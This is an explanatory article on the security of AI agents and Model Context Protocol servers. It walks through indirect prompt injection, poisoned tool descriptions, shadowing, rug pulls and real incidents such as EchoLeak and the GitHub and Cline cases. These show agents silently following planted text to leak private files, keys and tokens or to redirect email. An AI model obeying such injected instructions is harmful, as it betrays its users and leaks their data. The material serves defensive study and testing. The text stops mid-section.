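# Security testing of AI agents and Model Context Protocol servers

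## What are AI agents and MCP servers, and how do they work together?

An AI agent is a language model that can act through software tools, for example by searching a database, opening a file or sending a message. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the most widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, and an MCP server is a program that offers tools through it. Security testers look for ways an attacker or a mistake could make those tools do something their owner never authorised. They read the server's code, send requests to the running server, and give the whole agent hostile material to see how it behaves. Much of this comes from web application testing, but testers must now also account for a language model that chooses the next action based on text that may come from anyone.

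### The agent loop

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. A developer turns it into an agent by wrapping it in a program that runs a loop. On each pass, the program gives the model its context, which is all the text the model has available when it chooses its next step. The context consists of the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools, and a record of the task so far. The model then produces either an answer for the user or a tool call, which is short, structured text that names a tool and supplies its arguments. If the model produces a tool call, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the context and passes the context back to the model. The loop continues until the model gives a final answer or the program reaches a limit on steps or cost.

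The loop can also continue after a failed call. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification's section on tools, recommends that the application pass errors such as a wrong date format back to the model so it can correct the arguments and try again. An agent can therefore take many actions in response to one request, in an order nobody set in advance.

The model can reach the database or the mailbox only through ordinary software, which carries out the calls the model proposes in writing. That software is therefore the natural place for a check. A tool's result is harder to control because it enters the same context as the user's request. Developers can label the result as data and the request as an instruction, but models do not always process them accordingly.

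### Hosts, clients and servers

Before MCP, a developer who wanted an assistant to work with an issue tracker wrote a connector for that pair of products. Connecting ten assistants to twenty tools could take two hundred connectors. With a shared protocol, each product implements its own side once, for a total of thirty implementations.

The protocol has three roles. The host is the application that runs the model, such as the coding tool Claude Code. The server is the program that offers tools. The client is a connector inside the host that links it to a server, and the host creates a separate client for every server. In an example from the overview in the Model Context Protocol documentation, the editor Visual Studio Code creates one client when it connects to the server of Sentry, an error-monitoring service, and a second when it connects to a server for local files.

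Most of the responsibility falls on the host. Under Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), it controls which connections to allow, handles the user's consent, enforces security policy and combines the material from all its clients. Servers should receive only what they need for their own work. The full conversation stays with the host, and no server should be able to see into another. Text from different servers still mixes, however, because the host gives one model the descriptions and results from all of them. MCP also does not specify how a host uses its model or manages the context, so two hosts connected to the same server can expose their users to quite different risks.

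A server can offer three kinds of item, which the specification calls primitives. *Tools* are functions that the model can call. *Resources* are data to read, such as the contents of a file or a database record. *Prompts* here are reusable templates for working with the model. A database server might offer a tool that runs queries, a resource that describes the layout of the tables, and a prompt with worked examples of good queries.

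Security work focuses mostly on tools because they perform actions. A tool definition contains a name, a natural-language description and a schema of the tool's parameters. The description is important because the model has little other information about whether a tool fits the task. A definition can also include annotations about the tool's behaviour, which clients must treat as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

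There are two standard ways to run a server. With stdio, short for standard input and output, the client starts the server as a process on the user's own machine, and they exchange lines of text through the process's input and output streams. With Streamable HTTP, the server runs independently, usually on another machine, and the client sends each message as a web request to a single address. A local server typically has one client, while a remote server typically has many. The messages mean the same with both methods, according to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026). They follow JSON-RPC, a convention for asking another program to run a named function and return the result.

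### An office assistant at work

Consider an office assistant in a small software company. Its host connects to three servers.

| Server | How it runs | What the assistant can do with it | Whose text it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue tracker | Remote, over HTTP | List, read and comment on issues | Anyone's: customers and strangers can open issues |
| File store | Local process, over stdio | Search and read the company's private files | Employees' |
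| Email | Remote, over HTTP | Send a message to any address | Nobody's: the assistant can send but not read |

An employee asks the assistant to summarise the issues customers opened this week and email the summary to the support team. Each client has already sent its server a `tools/list` request and received the server's tool definitions. The host has merged the three lists and placed the descriptions in the context, alongside the employee's request. A host with many servers can instead load definitions as needed. One of the tools is `list_issues`, described as returning the issues opened since a given date.

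The model matches the request to that description and produces a call. The host intercepts the call and routes it to the tracker's client, which sends a message along these lines:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "list_issues",
    "arguments": { "opened_since": "2026-10-05" }
  }
}
```

A real message also carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities. The tracker's server checks the arguments, looks up the issues and returns their text. The host adds that text to the model's context, which now includes, in the customers' own words, a complaint about slow logins, a request for a dark colour scheme and a dozen other items. The model writes a summary and proposes a second call, to `send_email`. The host pauses and shows the employee the recipient and the text. She approves, the email server sends the email and returns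 a confirmation, and the model writes a final line confirming that the summary was sent.

The host's developer chose to add that pause. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call and that applications ask for confirmation, but it does not require either or prescribe a particular form of user interaction. A host that sends email without asking can still exchange valid MCP messages.

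A server can also add, withdraw or rewrite tools while the assistant is in use. A client that has subscribed to notifications should receive one when the tool list changes and fetch the list again, but delivery is not guaranteed, so the documentation advises clients to check for changes themselves as well.

### Prompt injection and permission

Nothing went wrong in that request, but the assistant read text written by strangers while it had access to private files and an email account, and an attacker could exploit this combination. *Prompt injection* is text from an attacker that the model treats as an instruction. It is called *indirect* when the text arrives through data the agent reads, such as an issue in the tracker, and *tool poisoning* when the text is in a tool's definition.

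*Authentication* establishes who is making a request, and *authorization* determines what they may do. The tracker authenticates the assistant's connection by confirming that it belongs to this employee's account. It then authorizes particular actions, so she might be allowed to read issues but not delete them.

OAuth is a widely used standard for granting an application part of a user's permissions. The employee logs in with the service and agrees to certain kinds of access. The application then receives an access token, a string that it attaches to its requests, so it never needs her password. The November 2025 revision of the MCP specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) assigns OAuth roles to the parties in MCP. The client makes requests on the user's behalf, a protected server accepts access tokens with those requests, and an authorization server, which a separate organisation may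 run, issues the tokens.

OAuth does little to protect against prompt injection. A token shows that a request comes from an application the employee has approved, but not that she wanted this particular email sent. The token would be just as valid if a stranger's text in the tracker had led the model to propose the email.

### From Anthropic's release to the revision of July 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released MCP as an open standard in November 2024. Two of its engineers, David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers, created the protocol. OpenAI adopted it in March 2025, and Google announced its support in April. In December 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block set up the Agentic AI Foundation as a fund within the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic donated MCP to it.

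Downloads suggest that use of MCP has grown fast. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that the protocol's software development kits, which programmers use to build clients and servers, are downloaded more than 400 million times a month, and that this number has quadrupled within the year. The maintainers' announcement on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, published the same day, gives close to half a billion for the main kits. Neither figure measures the number of users or running servers, since automated build systems download the same library repeatedly. By comparison, Claude's directory of connectors listed a little over 950 servers in July.

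The fifth release of the MCP specification, dated 28 July 2026, changed how every request works. Jaiswal (2026) explains why in *MCP 2026-07-28*. The original design assumed one application communicating with one process on the same machine, and a lasting connection suited that arrangement. Organisations then began to run servers as large web services, with many identical copies behind a load balancer, which spreads incoming requests among them.

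Lasting connections worked poorly when a server ran as several copies. Under the protocol's previous revision, a client opened with a handshake in which the two sides agreed on a version and exchanged lists of capabilities. Over HTTP, the server could then issue a session identifier, which the client attached to everything it sent afterwards. Only the copy that had issued the identifier held the session, so the operator had to route each client back to that copy or give all the copies a shared session store.

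The new revision removes the handshake and the session. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), each request now carries its own protocol version and client capabilities, so any copy of the server can answer it. A client can send a separate request, `server/discover`, to check what a server supports beforehand. Over HTTP, the client also repeats the method in the request headers, along with the tool's name if it is calling a tool. A gateway, which relays traffic between agents and servers, can then identify the tool without reading the message body. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires a server that processes the body to reject the message if the headers and body disagree.

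Some tasks still take several calls, such as filling a shopping basket or using an open browser window. The server creates a handle for the task, an identifier such as `bsk_a1b2c3`, and returns it as an ordinary tool result. The model then includes the handle as an argument in later calls. This kind of identifier used to be carried in the transport, outside the model's context. It is now text in that context, and the server should check on every call that the caller has a right to use the handle.

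Servers also can no longer start their own requests. A server that needs a confirmation or a missing detail during a call now returns a result listing what it needs, and the client repeats the original call with the answers attached. When the maintainers presented the release candidate on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog in May, they said the change was meant to ensure that every question the user sees traces back to something the user or the agent started. This reason is relevant to security as well as engineering.

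Authorization became stricter in the same release. One MCP client often deals with many servers and several authorization servers, and an attacker can exploit a client that mistakes one for another. When an authorization response includes its issuer, the client must now check it against the issuer it has on record, and it must not reuse credentials from one authorization server at another. The maintainers also deprecated Dynamic Client Registration, in which a client registers itself with an authorization server, and replaced it with a published document that describes the client. They deprecated sampling too, which lets a server request text from the host's model. Deprecated features keep working for at least twelve months.

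The July revision appears to be the current one. On 22 August, *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) presented plans for the next release. Older software will remain in use for some time, however, so the specification includes rules for new clients and servers to recognise software from the earlier, session-based revisions and fall back to the older behaviour. A server that issues session identifiers may be correctly following an older revision, so it helps to check the version first.

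## How can text that an agent reads turn its tools against its user?

A language model receives its context as one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. Developers train models to give the user's words more weight than a tool's output, but nothing outside the model enforces this priority. If a customer's issue contains a sentence phrased as an instruction, the model may act on it as if the employee had written it.

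SQL injection is a similar problem with a reliable remedy. An attacker types part of a database command into a web form, and a careless program pastes it into a command of its own. The remedy is to send the command and the form's contents to the database separately, so the database never interprets the contents as a command. Today's language models have no such second channel, and the developer Simon Willison writes that they "will trust anything that can send them convincing sounding tokens". Reddy and Gujral point out in *EchoLeak* (2025) that a program also cannot check free prose against a fixed format. They suggest wrapping outside text in tags and instructing the model not to obey anything inside them. That may help, but the model can fail to follow this instruction because it is also just text in the context.

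Early work on prompt injection concerned attackers who typed the hostile text themselves. According to Reddy and Gujral, Perez and Ribeiro described in 2022 how such attacks aimed to replace the developer's task with another or extract the developer's hidden instructions. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues demonstrated indirect prompt injection by hiding text in a web page. A chatbot that read the page followed the hidden text instead of its own rules, so the attacker no longer needed access to the conversation. A chatbot without tools could still do little more than mislead its user. With agents, according to Microsoft (2026), an injection that would only have biased a summary can now trigger an action.

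### A planted issue in the tracker

An attacker's text can reach the model through the result of an ordinary tool call. Suppose the employee asks the office assistant for the same weekly summary, but this week a stranger has opened an issue that begins as a complaint about slow logins. In a later paragraph meant for the model, the stranger claims that the summary needs details from the company's latest customer contract, and that a copy of the contract has to go to an address outside the company.

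1. The model calls `list_issues`, and the tracker returns the planted issue with all the others. The host adds them to the context.
2. The model treats the paragraph as part of its task and proposes a search of the file store for the contract.
3. The file store's server finds the request valid, because this employee may read the contract, and returns the text.
4. The model proposes a call to `send_email`, with the outside address as the recipient and the contract in the body.
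5. If the host asks for approval, the employee sees the recipient and the text. If she has turned approval off or clicks without reading, the email server sends the message.

All three servers worked correctly. The tracker accepts issues from strangers by design, the file store answered an authorised request, and the email server sent a well-formed message. Security engineers call the assistant a *confused deputy*, meaning a program that is tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. Here, the stranger has no right to read the contract and exploits the assistant's right to read it.

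The attacker in this example controls only one issue. The employee sees her own request, possibly an approval dialog, and a summary that may look normal. She would have to open the planted issue or read the record of tool calls to find out what happened.

Web pages, incoming emails and shared documents can carry an injection in the same way. So can error messages, since hosts pass many of them back to the model. Coding agents are also exposed through files such as `AGENTS.md`, which they read for instructions about a project. According to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, the security company Forever Security found one of these files in a customer's Downloads folder. It looked like engineering notes but contained instructions to install malware and send out session tokens, which can give their holder access to a logged-in account. The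 company reproduced the attack with the coding agents Codex and Claude Code. It says it stopped the original attack before any meaningful damage, but it could not determine how the file had reached the folder. The company is the only source for the claim that this was a live attack.

### Poisoned tool descriptions

A server's operator can also put hostile text in a tool's definition. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) named this attack "tool poisoning" and demonstrated it on Cursor, a popular coding application. The researchers built a server with a tool that added two numbers and took a third parameter for a side note. The tool's description contained an instruction to read two files on the user's machine and pass their contents in that parameter. One file held Cursor's settings for other MCP servers, which often include credentials. The other was a private SSH key,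 which can let its holder log in to the user's remote machines.

The user had asked only for a sum, but Cursor's agent read both files and sent them to the server. Cursor requested confirmation, but its dialog showed a short summary of the call, and even the expanded view hid the key. The description also included an instruction to explain the arithmetic in detail, to distract the user.

In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven MCP clients against tool poisoning and found that five did not check the server's descriptions for suspicious content before passing them to the model. Claude Desktop and Cline, a coding tool, display every argument in their approval dialogs, but the user has to scroll sideways to read a long value to the end, so an attacker can place stolen data where few people will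 look. Trail of Bits' *Model Context Protocol* describes how, in command-line applications, codes that normally control colours and the cursor can make part of a description invisible on the screen while the model still receives it.

Huang and colleagues ran six of the seven clients with the same model and found that security outcomes differed between them. They conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. Their experiment is good evidence that the client matters, but it cannot show which matters more because it held the model nearly constant.

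A poisoned tool can also cause the model to send stolen data out through a different tool. In an example from Snyk's *How to Detect Tool Poisoning in MCP Server Security* (2025), the description of a tool for finding software packages contains instructions to take an access token from a settings file and send it to an outside address with a separate web tool. The package tool receives only a search term, so someone who inspected only the traffic to its server would miss the theft.

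### Descriptions that act before any tool call

The security firm Trail of Bits studied the same weakness in April 2025, focusing on its timing. A new server's descriptions typically enter the model's context as soon as the client connects, before the user has approved any call. The firm's *Jumping the line* calls this "line jumping" and notes that other researchers call it tool poisoning.

In the test, a malicious server's tool description falsely claimed that the user's operating system needed a special prefix on every command. The prefix was itself a command that gave every account on the machine read and write access to the user's home directory. Claude Desktop and the other clients tested added the prefix when they worked with other tools. The attack only required the malicious server to be connected, so a user who never approves a call to its tool remains exposed until she disconnects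 the server. A host that loads descriptions only when they seem relevant reduces this exposure, but the text still takes effect before the tool runs.

A human reviewer could have missed the prefix. Trail of Bits points out that people tend to ask an assistant about things they do not know well, and a developer who needs help with an unfamiliar system is unlikely to recognise one harmful part of a command. Many coding applications also let users turn on automatic execution.

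Hostile text can also stay inactive until something triggers it. In another attack that Trail of Bits describes, the tool description contains a trigger phrase. When the phrase comes up in conversation, the model sends the whole conversation history to the attacker. A tester who connected the server and tried a few unrelated requests would see nothing wrong.

### One server's influence on another server's tools

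Invariant Labs also connected Cursor to two servers at once, a trustworthy one with a tool for sending email and a malicious one. The malicious server again offered a tool for adding numbers, but this time the tool's description falsely claimed that, for technical reasons, every email had to go to a certain address. When the user asked the agent to email a named person, it sent the message to the attacker instead. The agent did not tell the user about the change, which was visible only in the arguments of the tool call.

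Invariant Labs calls this *shadowing*. The user may never use the malicious tool, and the call log may list only calls to the trusted email server. In the office assistant, a fourth server that converts currencies could redirect the employee's email this way, even if the company had thoroughly examined the email server and found no problems.

MCP keeps servers' connections separate, but it doesn't keep the servers separate inside the model's context. Trail of Bits explains that the model can therefore follow a malicious server's instructions when using another server's tools. The risk of adding a server thus depends on what else the host is connected to. For example, a server that seems harmless when the only other server is a calculator could do a great deal of damage if the host is also connected to a mailbox.

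### Changes after approval

A server's operator can change its tool descriptions after a company has read them all and connected the server, which can expose the company to an attack called a *rug pull*. Invariant Labs compares this to a known problem with public software libraries, where an author can upload a clean package and add harmful code in a later version.

Microsoft gives an example of a rug pull in a finance department. The team's agent helps analysts with suppliers' invoices and connects to a database of approved suppliers, to Outlook and to an outside MCP server that checks bank details. The head of the team approves the outside server without a separate security review. Later, a developer updates that server. The tool's name and the summary shown to users stay the same, but the full description now contains an instruction to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach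 a summary of them to the next check, supposedly to help detect fraud.

An analyst then asks a routine question about one supplier. The agent gathers the invoices with the analyst's own permissions and sends the summary to the approved server. The server returns a plausible answer and passes the invoice data to the attacker. The agent is normally allowed to take each of these steps, so the default settings may raise no alert. Microsoft writes that the scenario reflects techniques "observed in 2026" against enterprise agents, but it names no affected organisation and does not present these events as a real incident. The scenario is best read as a worked example from a vendor that also sells the controls it recommends.

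The attack works only if the host accepts the new description without anyone's approval. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) argues that the July 2026 revision shifted more security enforcement from the protocol to the developers who build on it.

Both Invariant Labs and Trail of Bits recommend *pinning*. The host stores a fingerprint of each description when the user approves it, compares the fingerprint on later connections, and asks for approval again if the text has changed. This catches changed descriptions but not those that were malicious when approved, which may be the more common problem. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports on a study by the security vendor Ox Security, covering July to October 2026. Of the suspicious MCP servers in the study, 82% were already malicious in the first version the researchers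 saw, and 67% ran on the publisher's own infrastructure, where outsiders could not verify the code. The operator of such a server can change what a tool does without changing its description, so the fingerprint still matches.

### Three conditions for data theft

An injection can lead to data theft only if the agent meets all three conditions of what Willison (2025) calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send information out. The office assistant's file store provides the first, its tracker the second, and its email server the third.

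This is why reviewing each server separately can miss the danger. It also gives the company three places to intervene, though each intervention limits what the assistant can do.

| Condition removed | One way to do it | What an attacker can still do | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | Disconnect the file store | Have the assistant send false or embarrassing messages | Answers based on company files |
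| Untrusted text | Let the assistant read only issues that employees wrote | Use another source of text, such as a poisoned tool description | Summaries of customers' issues, which was the original task |
| A way out | Allow email to colleagues only, and block comments and external links | Distort the summary, or expose a file to colleagues who should not see it | Replies to customers |

Removing a condition completely is difficult. After the company restricts email, the office assistant can still comment on issues, and if customers can read those comments, an attacker can collect the contract from the tracker. Any tool on a server that the attacker runs can also leak data, because the attacker receives its arguments. An image in the assistant's answer can leak data too if the application automatically fetches it from an outside address.

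Untrusted text can be just as hard to exclude. A company might allow only text from employees, but an employee can paste a customer's complaint into an internal document. The conditions can also be met at different times. If the assistant reads a planted issue in the morning and opens a contract in the afternoon, both may be in the same context.

The three conditions concern data theft specifically. Willison warns separately about combining untrusted text with any tools that act on the user's behalf. For instance, an agent that can delete issues could do lasting damage after an injection even if it had no access to private data and no way to send data out.

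### GitHub's MCP server, May 2025

In May 2025, Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack that closely resembles the planted issue in the office example. It affected the official MCP server of GitHub, the service on which many programmers store and discuss code. In *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), the researchers set up one public repository, or code project, and several private ones under the same account. The attacker only needed to be able to open an issue on the public repository, which anyone with a GitHub account can do.

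The researchers planted an issue that asked for information about the project's author. The user then asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Claude Desktop, to look at the repository's open issues. The agent read the planted issue, fetched material from the private repositories and published it in a pull request (a proposed change to the code) that anyone could read. The leaked material included the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

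Claude Desktop asks for approval of each call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. The researchers ran the attack on their own demonstration repositories, not on a real victim's. They concluded that the leak came from combining access rights and strangers' text in one agent, so the server's code had no flaw for GitHub to fix. They suggested limiting an agent to one repository per session. Invariant Labs sells software that enforces such rules, but its diagnosis does not depend on the product.

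In August 2025, GitHub changed the server to block calls that would put an exposed secret, such as a password or key, into a public repository (GitHub, 2025). This prevents some leaks, but a salary or a travel plan would not normally count as a secret. In December, GitHub began to remove hidden text, such as invisible characters, from issues and pull requests by default (GitHub, 2025). This filter does not remove instructions written in visible text.

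The December release also introduced an optional lockdown mode. For public repositories, it withholds content written by anyone without permission to change the code. This removes most of the untrusted text, but it is a serious drawback for a project that depends on reports from outsiders. When a developer proposed a similar filter earlier in the year, DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* called the idea interesting but, for that reason, crude. Neither of GitHub's announcements mentions the Invariant Labs demonstration, so the link between them is an inference.

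Lockdown mode later turned out to have a flaw. According to Docker's *CVE-2026-48529*, a server with several users kept checking permissions under the identity of the first person who logged in, so it could make the wrong decision for everyone else and let through content it should have withheld.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, January to June 2025

Researchers at Aim Security found that they could extract a company's internal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads an employee's email and files, just by sending the employee an email. Reddy and Gujral reconstruct the attack, known as EchoLeak. The email contained instructions written to look like ordinary business text. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material and wrote an answer that included an image address containing the stolen data. When the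 employee's application tried to load the image, it sent the data to the attacker.

The employee did not have to click on anything or even open the email. Copilot could not send email in this attack, so a review that looked only for tools that send messages would have missed how data could leave. The researchers got past each of Microsoft's several defences, which included a filter for injected instructions and restrictions on links and outside images.

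Aim Security reported the problem privately in January 2025. Microsoft repaired its servers in May, and both companies published details on 11 June. Customers did not need to act, and Microsoft reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack against them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

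Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first real-world exploit of its kind. It was real-world in that it worked on a widely used commercial product, but it remained a controlled demonstration by researchers. Willison (2025) calls it an extended version of an attack that researchers had already found in a dozen products.

In a related demonstration, ShadowLeak, the attacker also sent an email with hidden instructions, this one targeting ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when it had access to a Gmail account. The stolen data left from the research service's servers, not the user's computer, so a company monitoring its own machines and network might have recorded nothing. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* dates the report to June 2025 and the fix to early August, and found no evidence of a public campaign against victims.

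### Cline, December 2025 to February 2026

The Cline case ended in a real attack. Cline is a coding tool that its developers maintain in a public GitHub repository. On 21 December 2025, they added an agent that automatically read and sorted new issues. Any GitHub user could open an issue, and the agent could run commands on its host machine. It was a coding agent that used built-in tools rather than an MCP server.

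In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan, 2026) found that an instruction in an issue's title could make the agent run an attacker's code. He confirmed this in a copy of the repository. The agent had few permissions on GitHub and could not change Cline's code, so a review limited to its own permissions would have judged it fairly safe. But its automated job shared a store of temporary files with the job that published Cline's nightly releases. An attacker could leave altered files there and wait for the release job to load them, which would expose the credentials for publishing new versions.

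Khan reported the problem on 1 January, tried several more times to reach the company without success, and published his findings on 9 February. In *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account, Rizwan (2026) writes that the company removed the agent within thirty minutes and started to replace its credentials, but deleted the wrong token for npm, a public library of JavaScript software. On 17 February, someone used the still-valid token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. It installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent, on the computer of everyone who installed the update.

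The version was available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) repeats an estimate of about 4,000 downloads, which may not mean 4,000 separate machines. Cline reported that the release contained no malicious code and that nobody had accessed user data. It now publishes without long-lived npm tokens and says any future automation of this kind will be read-only and unable to run commands.

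The unauthorised release is beyond doubt, but the attacker's first step is less certain. Khan saw suspicious failures in Cline's nightly release job between 31 January and 3 February, before he had published anything. He considered the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in but could not confirm that the attacker had used it. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), a separate analysis, traces the attacker's entry to a specific issue whose title contained a prompt injection. Rizwan explains how the agent could have exposed the credentials but does not identify the issue the attacker used.

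## What goes wrong in MCP servers even when no model is deceived?

An attacker can sometimes get a company's data without misleading a model, because an MCP server is an ordinary program that answers requests. Anyone who can reach it over a network can send it a `tools/call` message without using a model. Many of the weaknesses testers find in these servers have therefore been familiar from web applications for years.

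The damage can be serious because MCP servers often have a standing login to a production database or a cloud account. The protocol defines the messages between client and server, but developers decide how callers authenticate, how the server stores its own credentials and what it may do in the system behind it. In research presented in 2026, the security company Akamai examined about 300 official MCP servers and found that their security varied widely, though its researchers had expected a common baseline.

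### Tool arguments in commands, queries and paths

A tool's arguments come from outside the server, whether a model or an attacker's script wrote them. The server becomes vulnerable when its code builds something from an argument without checking it.

| Flaw | Example in an MCP server | What an attacker gains | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command injection | A tool that converts documents inserts the file name into an operating-system command | A crafted name runs a second command on the server's machine | Start the converter directly and pass the name as a separate value |
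| SQL injection | A reporting tool pastes a customer's name into a database query | A crafted name changes what the query does | Send the query and the name to the database separately |
| Path traversal | A file tool adds the requested path to the name of its permitted folder | A crafted path leads out of that folder to other files | Work out the final location first, then check that it is inside the folder |
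| Server-side request forgery (SSRF) | A tool fetches any web address it receives | The server fetches internal pages that the attacker could not reach | Refuse internal addresses, including those reached through redirects |

The schema in a tool's definition offers little protection against these flaws. It can require a file name to be text, but a hostile file name meets that requirement too. A model hijacked by prompt injection can also supply the hostile argument, so these flaws extend what an attacker can do through prompt injection.

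SSRF is a particular risk for MCP servers because many of them exist to fetch pages. In an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Mohiuddin collects public reports of SSRF in a page-fetching server from the MCP project's own repository and in Microsoft's server for controlling a browser. The fetching server reportedly passed addresses on without checking where they led. An attacker could use a redirect, or a domain name that points to a harmless machine during a check and to an internal one a moment later. The browser server may have access to the user's browser profile, so a forged request could reach sites where the user is logged in. These reports come from issue trackers and carry less weight than confirmed vulnerabilities. The MCP project also warns that the servers in its repository are teaching examples and not ready for production, but developers who copy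 the code also copy its weaknesses.

A malicious server can use SSRF against the client. When a client prepares to log in, it fetches authorization details from addresses the server supplies. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes a server that supplies an address inside the client's network. If the client runs in a cloud, the address may belong to the internal service that issues cloud credentials, and an error message may then reveal part of the response to the attacker. The document advises clients to require encrypted connections, block private address ranges and apply the same checks to every redirect.

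### Doris, Pinot and Alibaba RDS

Akamai's researchers built an automated, AI-assisted tool to review how MCP servers authenticated callers and sent commands to backend systems. They name three vulnerable servers, all of which connect agents to databases.

The MCP server for Apache Doris, a database for fast analysis of large data sets, verified the user's login token, assigned the user a clearance level and checked each query before running it. But its query function also accepted a database name as a separate parameter, which it did not check. The server placed that name in front of the query, so an attacker could put SQL commands in the name. The query check examined only the first part of the combined text. An attacker still needed access to a client connected to the server. Apache released a patch on 30 December 2025, about a month after Akamai reported the problem.

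Apache Pinot is another analytics database, and the company StarTree maintains an MCP server for it. When an operator turned on HTTP, the server accepted connections on every network interface and required no login. It checked only that queries began with the word `SELECT`, which starts a request to read data in SQL, so anyone who could reach the server could read any table. Akamai writes that the flaw could allow a full takeover of the database, but it describes only the reading of tables. The flaw received a severity score of 10.0, the maximum. In October 2025, StarTree added optional OAuth, which keeps strangers out if the operator enables it, but the weak query check remained in the code.

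The third case is milder. Alibaba RDS is a managed database service, and one component of its MCP server lets callers search an index of table structures without logging in. The index may reveal the names and layout of tables, which help an attacker plan further steps, but not necessarily the data in them. Alibaba classified the report as "not applicable" and did not change the code. Akamai then reported the flaw to the CERT Coordination Center, which coordinates vulnerability disclosure.

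Akamai calls the three servers representative of a broader problem, but it does not say how many of the 300 servers have similar flaws. The review therefore shows that serious mistakes occur in well-known projects, but not how often. Akamai also sells products that protect such systems, though anyone can check the flaws against the servers' published code.

### Where servers keep their credentials

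Authorization is optional in MCP, and the specification's OAuth rules cover only servers that use HTTP. Under the specification, a stdio server should instead take its credentials from its environment. In practice, this usually means environment variables, named values that a program receives when it starts. Many hosts let the user write these values into the same settings file as the server's start command. A long-lived key may then be stored there in plain text, where other programs running under the user's account can read it. Invariant Labs' poisoned calculator targeted this kind of file in Cursor.

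A remote server may hold tokens for hundreds of users. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* covers token theft from a client's storage and from a server's cache or logs. Logs are easy to overlook, because a developer who records whole requests to find a bug also records the tokens in them.

The July 2026 revision creates another way for secrets to reach a log. A developer can have a tool argument copied into an HTTP header so that a gateway can route the request without reading its body. Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri of Akamai warn in *The New MCP Specification* that if the argument is a key or personal data, it will be visible to every proxy and logging system along the route.

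### A confused deputy without a model

The assistant was the confused deputy in the planted-issue example. *Security Best Practices* describes a version in which the deputy is an MCP server and no model takes part.

In this case, the server is a proxy that gives MCP clients access to another company's service, such as an online calendar. The calendar's authorization server treats the proxy as one application with one fixed client ID, no matter how many MCP clients use it. The proxy also lets new clients register themselves.

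1. The employee connects the office assistant to the proxy and approves the proxy on the calendar's consent screen. The authorization server stores a cookie in her browser to remember this.
2. The attacker registers his own client with the proxy and gives a web address he controls as the place to return to after login.
3. He sends the employee a link that starts a login for his client, and she clicks it.
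4. The calendar's authorization server receives a request from the proxy's familiar ID, finds the cookie and skips the consent screen. It sends an authorization code, which is a short-lived voucher for a token, to the proxy.
5. The proxy completes the login, creates an authorization code of its own and sends the employee's browser to the attacker's address with that code attached.
6. The attacker exchanges the code for an access token and can now use the calendar through the proxy as if he were the employee.

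She did give consent, but for a different client. The calendar's authorization server cannot tell the two apart because it sees only the proxy.

The proxy therefore has to ask for her consent itself before it sends her to the calendar's login. Its consent page must name the client, list the access it wants and show the address that will receive the result. The proxy must also keep a record of approved clients for each user and reject any return address that differs from the registered one. The July revision deprecated the form of self-registration used in step 2. Published client descriptions replace it, but the proxy still needs a consent page because an attacker can publish a description too.

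### Token passthrough

An authorization server normally issues an access token for a particular service, called the token's audience. In *token passthrough*, an MCP server accepts a token without checking its audience and forwards it to the service behind the server. Developers may find this convenient because the MCP server then needs no login of its own.

If an MCP server passes its clients' tokens on to the service behind it, an attacker can use the server as a relay. He steals a token that an employee uses with a different application and presents it to the MCP server, which forwards it, and the service returns the data. Investigators may have trouble tracing him because the service's logs can show a different source and identity from those of the server that forwarded the request. The MCP server may also be unable to read the token, and so unable to tell its clients apart. If the service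 limits the rate or type of requests according to the token's audience, those limits may fail too.

The Model Context Protocol specification forbids a server from passing a client's token to the service behind it. The client must name the server it wants to use when it requests a token, and the server must check that the token was issued for it. The server needs a separate token to reach the service behind it.

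Glama's copy of *ADR-005*, a design record for an MCP server that connects to the collaboration software Nextcloud, reports that the server had been sending the tokens it received straight on to Nextcloud. The developers planned two replacements. By default, each token would list both the MCP server and Nextcloud as audiences. Optionally, the server would exchange the token it received for a new one meant for Nextcloud. The default satisfies the audience check, but a thief who takes such a token from the MCP server can still use it directly at Nextcloud. The exchange avoids this but adds a step.

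### The dispute over starting local servers

To start a local server, a host reads a command from its configuration and runs it. The official MCP software development kits (SDKs) run any command they receive. If the command starts something other than an MCP server, the client reports an error, but only after the command has run.

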